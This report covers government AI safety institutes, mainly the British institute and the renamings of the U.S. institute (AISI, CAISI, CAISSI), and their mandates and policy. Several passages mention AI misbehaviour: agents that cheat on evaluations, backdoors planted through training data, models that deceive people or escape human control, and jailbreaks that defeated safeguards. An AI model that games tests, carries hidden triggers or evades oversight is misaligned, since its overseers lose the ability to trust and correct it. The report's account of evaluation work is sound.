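# Government AI safety institutes and the renaming of the U.S. institute: evaluation, standards and defence work

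## What a government AI safety institute is and how the first ones began

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests the most capable AI models, writes guidance on how to build and release them safely, and researches their risks. Most have no power to make a company hand over a model or to stop its release. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. By the end of 2024, nine countries and the European Union had joined an international network of these institutes.

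The U.S. body is a small office inside the Department of Commerce. The same office has had three names: the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since then. This report uses "the U.S. institute" when the name at the time does not matter. Its counterpart, the UK institute, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025.

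### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the class changes with every major release. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged that experts disagree about the term, and extended the new institute's scope to narrow systems, built for one task, where these could do great harm.

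An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers may ask it expert-level questions, set it a task such as breaking into a practice computer network, or attack it to see what information they can extract. The British department said that an evaluation is not a pass/fail exam and sets no conditions for release. In a pre-deployment evaluation, outsiders test the model before its developer releases it, when the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back.

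Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers often ask for a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because when a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, they can't tell whether it could have. How well the safeguards hold is a separate question. When the UK AI Safety Institute tested this on publicly available models in April 2024, even basic "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get round a refusal) succeeded, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024).

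The British department at first defined AI safety very broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It used "AI security" much more narrowly, to mean protecting AI systems against attack, theft and leaks. The institute's remit covered both from the first day.

### What an institute does and what it lacks

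*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical government bodies with no regulatory powers and a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, rather than AI policy at large. Their work consisted of research, standards, and cooperation with other governments and industry. Each kind of work involved evaluations, because research improves the tests, guidance builds on them, and governments exchange the results.

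An institute cannot require companies to provide their models, so it depends on them to volunteer access. In April 2024, the press reported that some developers were not giving the UK institute the access they had promised, though Araujo and colleagues note that the institute denied this. They think government status still gives an institute some leverage, because a company that refuses to cooperate may bring binding rules on itself. This is plausible, but the leverage depends on the strength of the threat of legislation, which varies with the government in power.

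A safety institute therefore lacks a regulator's legal power to order, fine or forbid. The British department ruled out these powers for its institute, which would not be responsible for release decisions or certify any system as safe. If the UK institute finds that a model gives real help to someone who wants to build a weapon, it can tell the developer and ministers, who decide what to do.

Safety institutes more closely resemble standards bodies. An organisation such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical rules after long consultation among companies and national delegations, partly because agreement takes time. Safety institutes work at an earlier stage, on test methods and draft guidance that a standards body might later adopt. Araujo and colleagues therefore distinguish developing standards from setting them. In 2024 they found concrete plans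 for setting standards only in the United States and the EU; Britain left that to a separate AI Standards Hub under the Alan Turing Institute, its national institute for data science and AI.

A safety institute differs from a military test office, which checks whether equipment that the armed forces plan to buy will work when soldiers use it. The institute mostly tests commercial products that its government may never buy, and examines what a criminal, a hostile state or a careless user could do with them. Their work overlaps when the capability being tested has military value, as skill in cyberattack does.

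Private evaluators are the hardest to distinguish from government institutes by method, since they run much the same tests and hire from the same small pool of people. They also predate the institutes. The British Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023) named ARC Evals as a partner, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. The case for a public body was that companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework", and that some tests require secret information. A tester has to know the correct answer to judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is dangerous, and in the most serious cases the correct answer is classified. Private groups do test for biological and cyber risks, so the British department went too far in concluding that only governments can run evaluations related to national security. But a private group cannot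 check a model against classified material without a government's permission.

### Two hard cases

The European AI Office, which the European Commission opened in early 2024, does most of what an institute does. It has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models as a core activity, and represents the EU among the institutes. But it is also backed by the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. A code of practice gives the details. Companies may choose not to follow the code, but they must then prove that they comply in some other, more burdensome way.

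Araujo and colleagues class the office as a contemporary of the first institutes, not as one of them. It is perhaps best described as a regulator with an institute inside it. Safety institutes usually have no power to enforce laws, but the office shows that one agency can both test models and enforce a law. Such an agency might write technically sounder rules. According to Araujo and colleagues, it would also face more bureaucracy and political conflict, which the first institutes avoided by staying small and technical.

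A Chinese AI Safety Network existed by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and could not tell whether the projects on its English-language website were its own or work that its members would have done anyway. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes launched a more prominent body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Singapore also made its institute out of an existing centre, but the Chinese association is a coalition of organisations, without a government that runs the tests and answers for the results. The association can represent Chinese experts abroad, as an institute would, while official work on AI safety happens elsewhere. For example, TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has published technical guidance on testing generative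 AI that covers political content as well as long-term risks such as models that deceive people or copy themselves.

### The British taskforce

The model for government AI safety institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce and soon appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. According to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the taskforce had an initial £100 million, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and was based on the country's Vaccine Taskforce.

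When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the technology department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. Only one was a frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce counted more than 50 years of frontier AI experience among its researchers, its main measure of progress. In September 2023 it became the Frontier AI Taskforce and named an advisory board. AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio sat on the board alongside a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, so the intelligence services were involved well before the organisation's name included "security".

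Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to a letter to Parliament from his technology secretary (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It opened on 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit. The Frontier AI Taskforce's research team became the core of the institute, while the taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the technology secretary's department. Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, as long as the need remained.

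At the summit, 28 signatories, including the United States, China and the EU, agreed to a declaration on the risks of AI. More usefully for the institute, nine leading companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release (Hogarth, 2024, *third progress report*). By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers, wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun pre-deployment tests. By May it had more than 30, planned to open an office in San Francisco, and had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

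### The U.S. institute and its home in NIST

The American institute began in the same week. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (2023), a long set of instructions to federal agencies about AI. Days later, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at the British summit, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that it would set up an institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models".

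Several other agencies work in the same field. The Department of Commerce promotes American business, and NIST is its measurement laboratory. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, so it can prohibit exports, a power NIST lacks. NIST listed it among the four Commerce bureaus with large tasks under Biden's order. The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Defense Department, or the Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office promotes the use of AI across the armed forces. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power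 grids.

Raimondo's stated reason for choosing NIST, a measurement agency that does not regulate anyone, was its long history of developing standards. NIST was also already working on AI. In January 2023 it had published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI systems. The executive order gave it further assignments, due between June 2024 and January 2025, including guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults).

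American law also gave reason to choose an agency that was not a regulator. Congress had passed no statute giving any agency broad authority over AI, and still had not by June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Federal policy relied on existing powers and on voluntary commitments, some of which Raimondo had helped to obtain from leading companies in July 2023. A regulator would have had no AI law to enforce. Companies were more likely to share unreleased models with an agency that they already trusted with technical work and that could not fine them for what it found.

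NIST's mission statement, as presented in *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), begins with the promotion of "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness", so an institute within NIST was unlikely to treat safety as a brake on industry. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, told NIST's outside advisers in June 2024 that the institute believed safety breeds trust, trust gives people the confidence to adopt AI, and adoption speeds up innovation. She planned for the institute to build a new government capability to test frontier models directly, develop guidance on testing and safeguards, and do technical research, for example on how to interpret the inner workings of models. It would first test for capabilities that could threaten national security. The institute therefore emphasised both security and innovation under its original name, a year before the first renaming.

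The U.S. institute had a modest budget and a small staff. The fiscal 2024 spending bill gave NIST "up to $10 million" to establish it, according to the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Araujo and colleagues put its staff at around a dozen in October 2024, well under half the number of technical researchers that the UK institute had reported in May. The two institutes' budgets cover different periods and can't be compared exactly, but the U.S. institute was clearly the smaller, even though most of the leading developers were based in the United States. A consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and civil-society groups supported it through working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound and text).

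### The wave that followed

Other governments adopted the model within months, though they often intended their institutes to do a different job. Araujo and colleagues compiled most of what was public about these new institutes by October 2024.

| Body | Start | Where it sits | First funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | November 2023, from a taskforce announced in April | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million, initially for the taskforce |
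| U.S. institute | November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Became the country's institute in May 2024 | An existing research centre | About $37 million in 2022, before its new role |
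| Canada's AI Safety Institute | Funding announced in April 2024 | Federal industry ministry | C$50 million |

The institutes had similar names but did different work. The British and American institutes planned to develop new tests. Japan's said it would do no research and development of its own. Instead, it would survey the field, examine evaluation methods and help Japanese companies by matching the country's AI guidelines to NIST's framework. France had an AI evaluation centre but gave more weight to innovation than to safety. South Korea hosted the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and by November was funding research through its own institute. As late as October 2024, when much of the wave was still at the planning stage, Araujo and colleagues could find substantial published evaluations from only the British institute.

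Ten institutes running the same general tests on the same few American models would waste scarce experts' time and annoy the companies, which might also hesitate to let sensitive details about a model pass among ten governments. Araujo and colleagues suggested that countries specialise, with Japan, for example, working on the governance of computing hardware because of its place in the chip supply chain, but governments chose to coordinate first.

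Raimondo announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit. Its founding document was a statement of intent, not a treaty. According to the CSIS paper *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy had signed the statement, but the member list that the U.S. government confirmed in September left out both and included Kenya. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

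Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to find out whether different governments could test the same model and agree. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its "closed-domain hallucinations", in which a model asked to work from a given text adds things that are not in it. None of these is a dangerous capability. The exercise showed that small differences in method can change the results, according to NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024). Any claim that one institute's finding confirms another's therefore has to take differences in method into account.

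The members also agreed on a mission statement and six qualities that a risk assessment should have, including transparency and reproducibility. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The American share, $3.8 million, came from the foreign-aid agency USAID, not from the institute's own small budget.

At the same meeting, the United States announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a domestic body that proved important for the institute's later work. The U.S. institute led the taskforce, which brought together experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health to test models for risks in areas such as nuclear security, biology, cyberattack and conventional military capabilities.

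### An institute without a statute

Congress had funded the U.S. institute but had never passed a law creating it. A president had directed the Commerce Department to set it up in support of an executive order, which a later president could cancel without Congress. Donald Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

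The institute could keep operating after the order ended because its money came through NIST's appropriation, and NIST has its own basis in law and a long history of work on AI. But no law fixed the institute's name, tasks or size, so a commerce secretary could change any of them without a vote in Congress. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that in June 2025 Howard Lutnick renamed the office and gave it the task of representing American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

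Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI innovation and trustworthiness* described the U.S. institute as established "on a temporary basis" and urged Congress to authorise it permanently, with adequate funds and nonpartisan technical staff. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, took up the idea and drafted a bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They had not yet introduced the bill when Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* examined the draft in 2026.

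## The two renamings of the U.S. institute and what each changed

No statute prevented the executive branch from renaming the U.S. institute, and it did so twice in about sixteen months. The first renaming, in June 2025, came with a new list of duties. The second, in autumn 2026, followed a presidential order about vocabulary and left the wording of that list almost unchanged.

The names are a poor guide to this difference, since American officials use "safety", "security" and "standards" in several senses, sometimes within one document.

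### Safety, security and standards in the official texts

President Biden's 2023 executive order set out eight principles for AI policy. In the first, the White House paired safety with security, declaring that AI "must be safe and secure" and that this would require reliable, repeatable and standardised evaluations.

According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the institute's strategic vision of May 2024 rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. Neither principle defines the limits of safety, but the institute's plans give a better idea of what it covered. Nextgov recalled a year later that in March 2024 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke of reducing the risks of models and of watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that people can tell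 it from real content. Her testing plans put national security first, so "safety" covered AI help with weapons as well as fake images, and had no clear limit.

"Security" has at least three meanings. The narrow British meaning is the protection of AI systems themselves. A second is national security, which includes the danger of what a model can do for its user. A developer might guard a model so well that nobody can steal it or break its safeguards, while the model could still help an authorised user design a weapon. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave the institute work of both kinds. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, uses the word more broadly, to include the protection of an American industry. In the text published in the Federal Register (2026), promoting "AI innovation and security" includes hardening government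 and private information systems against outside threats and keeping adversaries from stealing American intellectual property.

None of these meanings covers a model that screens job applicants unfairly or gives bad medical advice, though the British government's broad 2023 definition of AI safety covered both.

The word "standards" causes the most confusion. At NIST it usually means technical rules that companies adopt voluntarily, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it in two other ways, in consecutive sentences, when he announced the first renaming on 3 June 2025. After complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He then promised that CAISI would keep commercial systems secure to "our national security standards". In an opinion article the next day, Carvao (2025) called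 this language "somewhat contradictory". The two sentences are consistent if "standards" means regulations in the first and a level of danger that the government won't accept in the second. But Lutnick named no such level, and CAISI had no power to enforce one.

### The months before the first renaming

Soon after cancelling Biden's order in January 2025, Donald Trump signed another (Federal Register, 2025). It required his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled order, including setting up the institute. Trump also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days. His administration published one in July, so the institute spent the first half of 2025 waiting for the new policy.

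The institute had no part in the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and Kelly left the same month. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, the institute narrowly escaped large cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office.

Two people familiar with the matter provided the name in that headline and expected the change within days. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities, including its international work. The administration then chose a different name, and Lutnick's announcement used "Standards and Innovation" in place of "Safety" and "Leadership".

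The draft is relevant to the later dispute over whether the names matter. If Axios's sources were right, some officials had been ready to keep the word "safety" under Trump, along with most of the old duties. In that case, dropping the word was a separate decision, not an inevitable result of the change of president. The Americans also did not follow Britain in switching to "Security".

### The mandate of June 2025

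The 2024 vision gave the institute the goals of advancing the science of AI safety, developing and spreading AI safety practices, and supporting institutions and coordination around AI safety. NIST linked these goals to gaps such as the lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and poor testing methods. In slides for its outside advisers, NIST added that the institute's tests and guidelines would "help accelerate the safe development of AI" at home and abroad.

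The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) replaced the three goals with six duties and used the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. CAISI would write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. It would also make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. Two more duties, which concerned foreign AI, were to assess what American and adversary systems could do and who was adopting them, and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. The last two were to coordinate with other agencies, including the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and to represent American interests abroad.

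| Subject | 2024 goals | June 2025 duties | Duties in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science of AI safety | First goal | Dropped | Absent |
| Guidance for developers | Practices of AI safety | Kept, but about the security of AI systems | Same as 2025 |
| Coordination with other countries on safety | Part of the third goal | Dropped | Absent |
| Focus on "demonstrable risks" | Absent | Added | Same as 2025 |
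| Assessment of foreign AI | Absent | Added | Same as 2025 |
| Opposition to foreign regulation | Absent | Added | Same as 2025 |
| Role as industry's main contact in government | Absent | Added | Same as 2025 |
| Work with defence and intelligence agencies | Absent, though under way by November 2024 | Added | Same as 2025 |

The department did not define "demonstrable risks", but it gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The term most naturally means risks that a tester can show in an experiment now. A more distant danger, such as people losing control of AI systems, fits less easily until someone designs a good test for it. The 2024 vision had treated immature testing methods as a gap for the institute to fill, but a mandate that begins with demonstrable risks gives the institute less reason to work where those methods are weakest.

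The limit has been loose in practice. The department wrote "such as" before its three examples, and the institute's research blog has since discussed AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a fault in model behavior that has little to do with weapons. The examples omit nuclear and conventional military risks, which the TRAINS Taskforce had covered since 2024. The word "unclassified" may partly explain the omission, since much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons is secret.

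The duties on foreign AI had no counterpart among the 2024 goals, and they treat American and foreign models differently. The department asked CAISI to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model act against its user. An attacker could also plant one in an American model by tampering with its training data, but no duty mentions this. The general duty to improve the security of AI systems could cover it, and the statement's introduction refers to threats in systems from the United States and abroad, so the difference is mainly one of emphasis. NIST lists CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI assessed another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, after its release in June.

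International work changed the most from 2024. Raimondo had wanted governments to coordinate on safety, though the institute also had commercial interests in mind and talked with allies about a level playing field for companies that operate globally. Under the 2025 statement, CAISI was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

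This made the same small office responsible for both advocacy and measurement. If CAISI found a serious fault in an American model while a foreign government was considering a rule against that fault, the finding would help the foreign government's case. Yet under its mandate, CAISI would have to oppose the rule if it was burdensome and unnecessary. There is no sign that CAISI ever softened a result for this reason, but foreign governments now have a reason to doubt a reassuring American evaluation, which they did not have in 2024. Technical cooperation has continued, and NIST's news pages include joint work by CAISI and the UK institute.

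### The order on "super intelligence"

The second renaming began in September 2026, when Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake and proposed "super intelligence" instead. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and Trump's order to use the term cites no other consultation.

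Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. Mills (2026) gives its number as 14434 in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord on super intelligence the same day, after a White House summit. The signatories included leaders of the frontier model developers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

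Under the order, agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Existing laws also keep their wording, as the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) noted, because a president cannot rewrite a statute. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as replacing one term with another.

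The order defines super intelligence using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which Trump's order of January 2025 had also used. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, including a spam filter.

A week before the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the term already had a much narrower meaning outside government. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Even some people who welcomed the new official term have used it differently from the order. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy programme in November. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond called artificial intelligence an umbrella term that includes chess engines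 and spam filters, and reserved "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects. Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

The difference between the two meanings could eventually affect the institute. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in law. That period ended on 28 November. Under the present definition, "SI systems" and "AI systems" cover the same systems. If Congress adopted a definition like Hammond's, and agencies then applied it to their own documents, a mandate to test "SI systems" would cover fewer systems than a mandate to test "AI systems", even if nobody edited the mandate.

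### When CAISI became CAISSI

By the afternoon of 30 September, a day after the order, NIST had changed the title of its general AI page, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*. The page still linked to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

The institute's own change is harder to date. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department seems to have announced it, whereas Lutnick announced the June 2025 change in a statement that included the new duties. The earliest dated evidence is an NSA press release (2026) that names the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as a partner in new security guidance and carries an image dated 16 October 2026. CAISI therefore most likely became CAISSI between 29 September and about 16 October.

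The same press release is good evidence that the order caused the renaming. In it, the NSA's office for the security of AI systems, formerly the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, appears as the Super Intelligence Security Center. Two offices in two departments changed their names in the same way within weeks of the order. It is much more likely that both were following the order than that Commerce had separately decided to rethink its institute.

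The new name also adds "Advancing" and puts "Innovation" ahead of "Standards", whereas a plain substitution would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The resulting acronym looks and sounds much like the old one, which may be the whole reason for these changes. The new word order would also suit a department that wants to stress innovation, but no official text supports that explanation over the simpler one.

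The institute's duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's web page as of late November, lists the same six in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still includes "demonstrable risks", the assessment of foreign systems and the opposition to foreign regulation. The only substantive difference is that CAISSI is to work on standards with "NIST staff", where the 2025 statement named the Information Technology Laboratory. That laboratory runs much of NIST's other AI work, so the change might reflect a reorganisation, but it might also be a routine edit. It could have been made at any time after June 2025.

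The institute's work also continued. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, NIST asks for public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Apart from the "SI" in its title, this is the kind of guidance CAISI had been producing. The institute's page still lists the GLM-5.2 assessment under CAISI's name.

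The autumn renaming may mainly affect people who know only the institute's name. The institute's mandate is to test commercial products for a few kinds of danger and to help the companies that make them, but "Center for Super Intelligence" sounds like an office that watches over machines smarter than people.

### Was the 2025 change only a change of label?

The second renaming changed almost nothing but wording. People disagree about what the first one changed, and each side's case depends on several premises that can be checked against the official texts.

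The first argument that only the name changed is that the institute stayed in NIST. The Commerce Department confirmed that it would "continue to operate within NIST".

The 2025 mandate kept the core of the institute's testing and added new assessments. Kelly had planned to start with capabilities that threaten national security, and the mandate lists cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that welcomed CAISI, traced NIST's evaluation of frontier AI back further, to Trump's first term. The draft that Axios described also suggests continuity, because it left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. The new assessments cover Chinese models, the adoption of foreign AI and international competition.

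OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to work with AISI on evaluations of their major models, and both partnerships continued after the renaming, but their terms changed. In June 2026 CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and described them as building on earlier partnerships that the parties had renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directives.

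Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would not quite follow, because an office can use the same host, tests and agreements for a new purpose. A test of a model's hacking skill can warn its developer about a danger before release, or it can show whether China is catching up. The tester does similar work in both cases, but a government that cares mostly about China's progress will choose different models to test and will want to hear about different results.

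The opposing case, that priorities changed, begins with the fact that AISI dealt to a degree with harms to society beyond national security. Examples include Kelly's interest in watermarking and the network's pledges for research on synthetic content. But the three goals of 2024 did not list any such harms, and some of NIST's broader work on them was always done outside the institute. The slides that set out AISI's goals list a programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI under other parts of NIST. AISI only partly had the role in fairness or misinformation that some people remember.

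None of the six duties in the 2025 mandate mentions synthetic content, discrimination or harm to individual users. The mandate does not prevent CAISI from studying these harms in the course of other work, but a small office with six explicit duties will rarely have time to do so.

The best-supported claim is that the department added service to industry to the institute's role. CAISI became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research, and took on defending American companies against foreign rules. AISI had also courted industry, through its consortium and Kelly's argument that safety speeds up adoption, but it had no mandate to defend companies against foreign regulators.

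The new text shows a change of priorities only if it affected what the office does, and there is some evidence that it did. In March 2026 NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for CAISI to its outside advisers: the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. The earlier slides had opened with the science of AI safety, but neither safety nor evaluation appears in the 2026 list. NIST also relaunched the institute's consortium with a focus on innovation and adoption.

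The institute's publications changed less than its slides. In 2026 NIST published technical reports on the statistics of evaluating language models and on monitoring AI systems after release, and AISI could have published either one. On balance, the argument that the institute's priorities changed is the stronger one, as long as it is limited to the purpose of the institute's results. It goes too far if it is taken to mean that an office devoted to social harms became one devoted to security, because security came first in the testing plans from the start.

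Neither argument shows how much the institute could do under any name. Axios thought NIST's funding would reveal more than the new name, and the administration was then proposing to cut NIST's budget. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, approved of CAISI's focus on security and evaluation, and told lawmakers that their challenge now was to give it enough resources and authority.

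## Safety and security in other countries' institutes

Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name on 14 February 2025, almost four months before Howard Lutnick did the same in Washington. But the two governments used "security" to cover different work. The Commerce Department added competition with China and resistance to foreign regulation, while the British government added crime and a partnership with its defence scientists. The British institute also later expanded its research on AI systems that escape human control, which most people would consider safety work.

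### Why Britain changed the name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy, days after the AI summit in Paris ended. Mark Say noted in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government already faced criticism for seeming to care less about AI safety, and that Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a new international agreement on AI.

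The UK government's stated reason for the new name was to reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications". Its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. The government also hoped the institute's work would raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its use across the economy. Elizabeth Kelly had argued much the same about safety when she ran the American institute.

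Kyle said on the day of the renaming that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told members in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better described what the team had always done. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. This is mostly right, since the intelligence services had a seat on the advisory board in 2023. But eWeek recalled that at the launch ministers wanted the institute to explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The renaming therefore narrowed the official remit, even if it made little difference to the daily work.

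The British government also sought closer ties with industry. On the day it renamed its institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which a separate Sovereign AI unit would manage. The agreement made the government a partner of a company whose models its institute tests. Britain did not give its institute a duty to defend companies against foreign rules, a duty the U.S. Commerce Department later gave the American institute.

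Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously but told Parliament that the AI Security Institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download and run an open model, also called an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or enforce safeguards on it. The institute later found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber skills as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. It put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI assessed the same two models, but under a mandate that singles out the systems of America's adversaries. The British comparison is more useful for judging how soon a dangerous skill will become freely available, whichever country the model comes from.

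### What left the remit and what stayed

Bias and freedom of speech were explicitly removed from the remit. Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias and discrimination elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that a system is fit for use).

TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* predicted a larger change, in which the institute would shift from misinformation and AI's effects on society to cyberattacks and similar threats. The institute's later plans don't match this prediction. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, covers six areas of risk, and hostile users are the main concern in only three.

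| Research area | What it covers | Main source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Attacks on or through computer systems | A hostile user |
| Dual-use science | Misuse of AI that is highly capable at scientific tasks | A hostile user |
| Criminal misuse | Help with a range of crimes | A criminal user |
| Autonomous systems | AI that gets out of control or does harm without real human oversight | The AI system, sometimes after misuse |
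| Societal resilience | Effects on the economy and society as AI spreads | Ordinary use on a large scale |
| Human influence | AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people | A user, a company or the AI system |

Two of the institute's research areas, societal resilience and human influence, are not security in any usual sense. As part of its work on human influence, the institute ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and published the results in the journal *Science*. This work is close to the study of misinformation, which TechRadar expected the institute to give up.

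The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI policies, reached the opposite conclusion from TechRadar. Its *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new mandate as broader because it covers both safety and security. But the institute had covered both since 2023, and the clearest addition in 2025 was the team working on crime.

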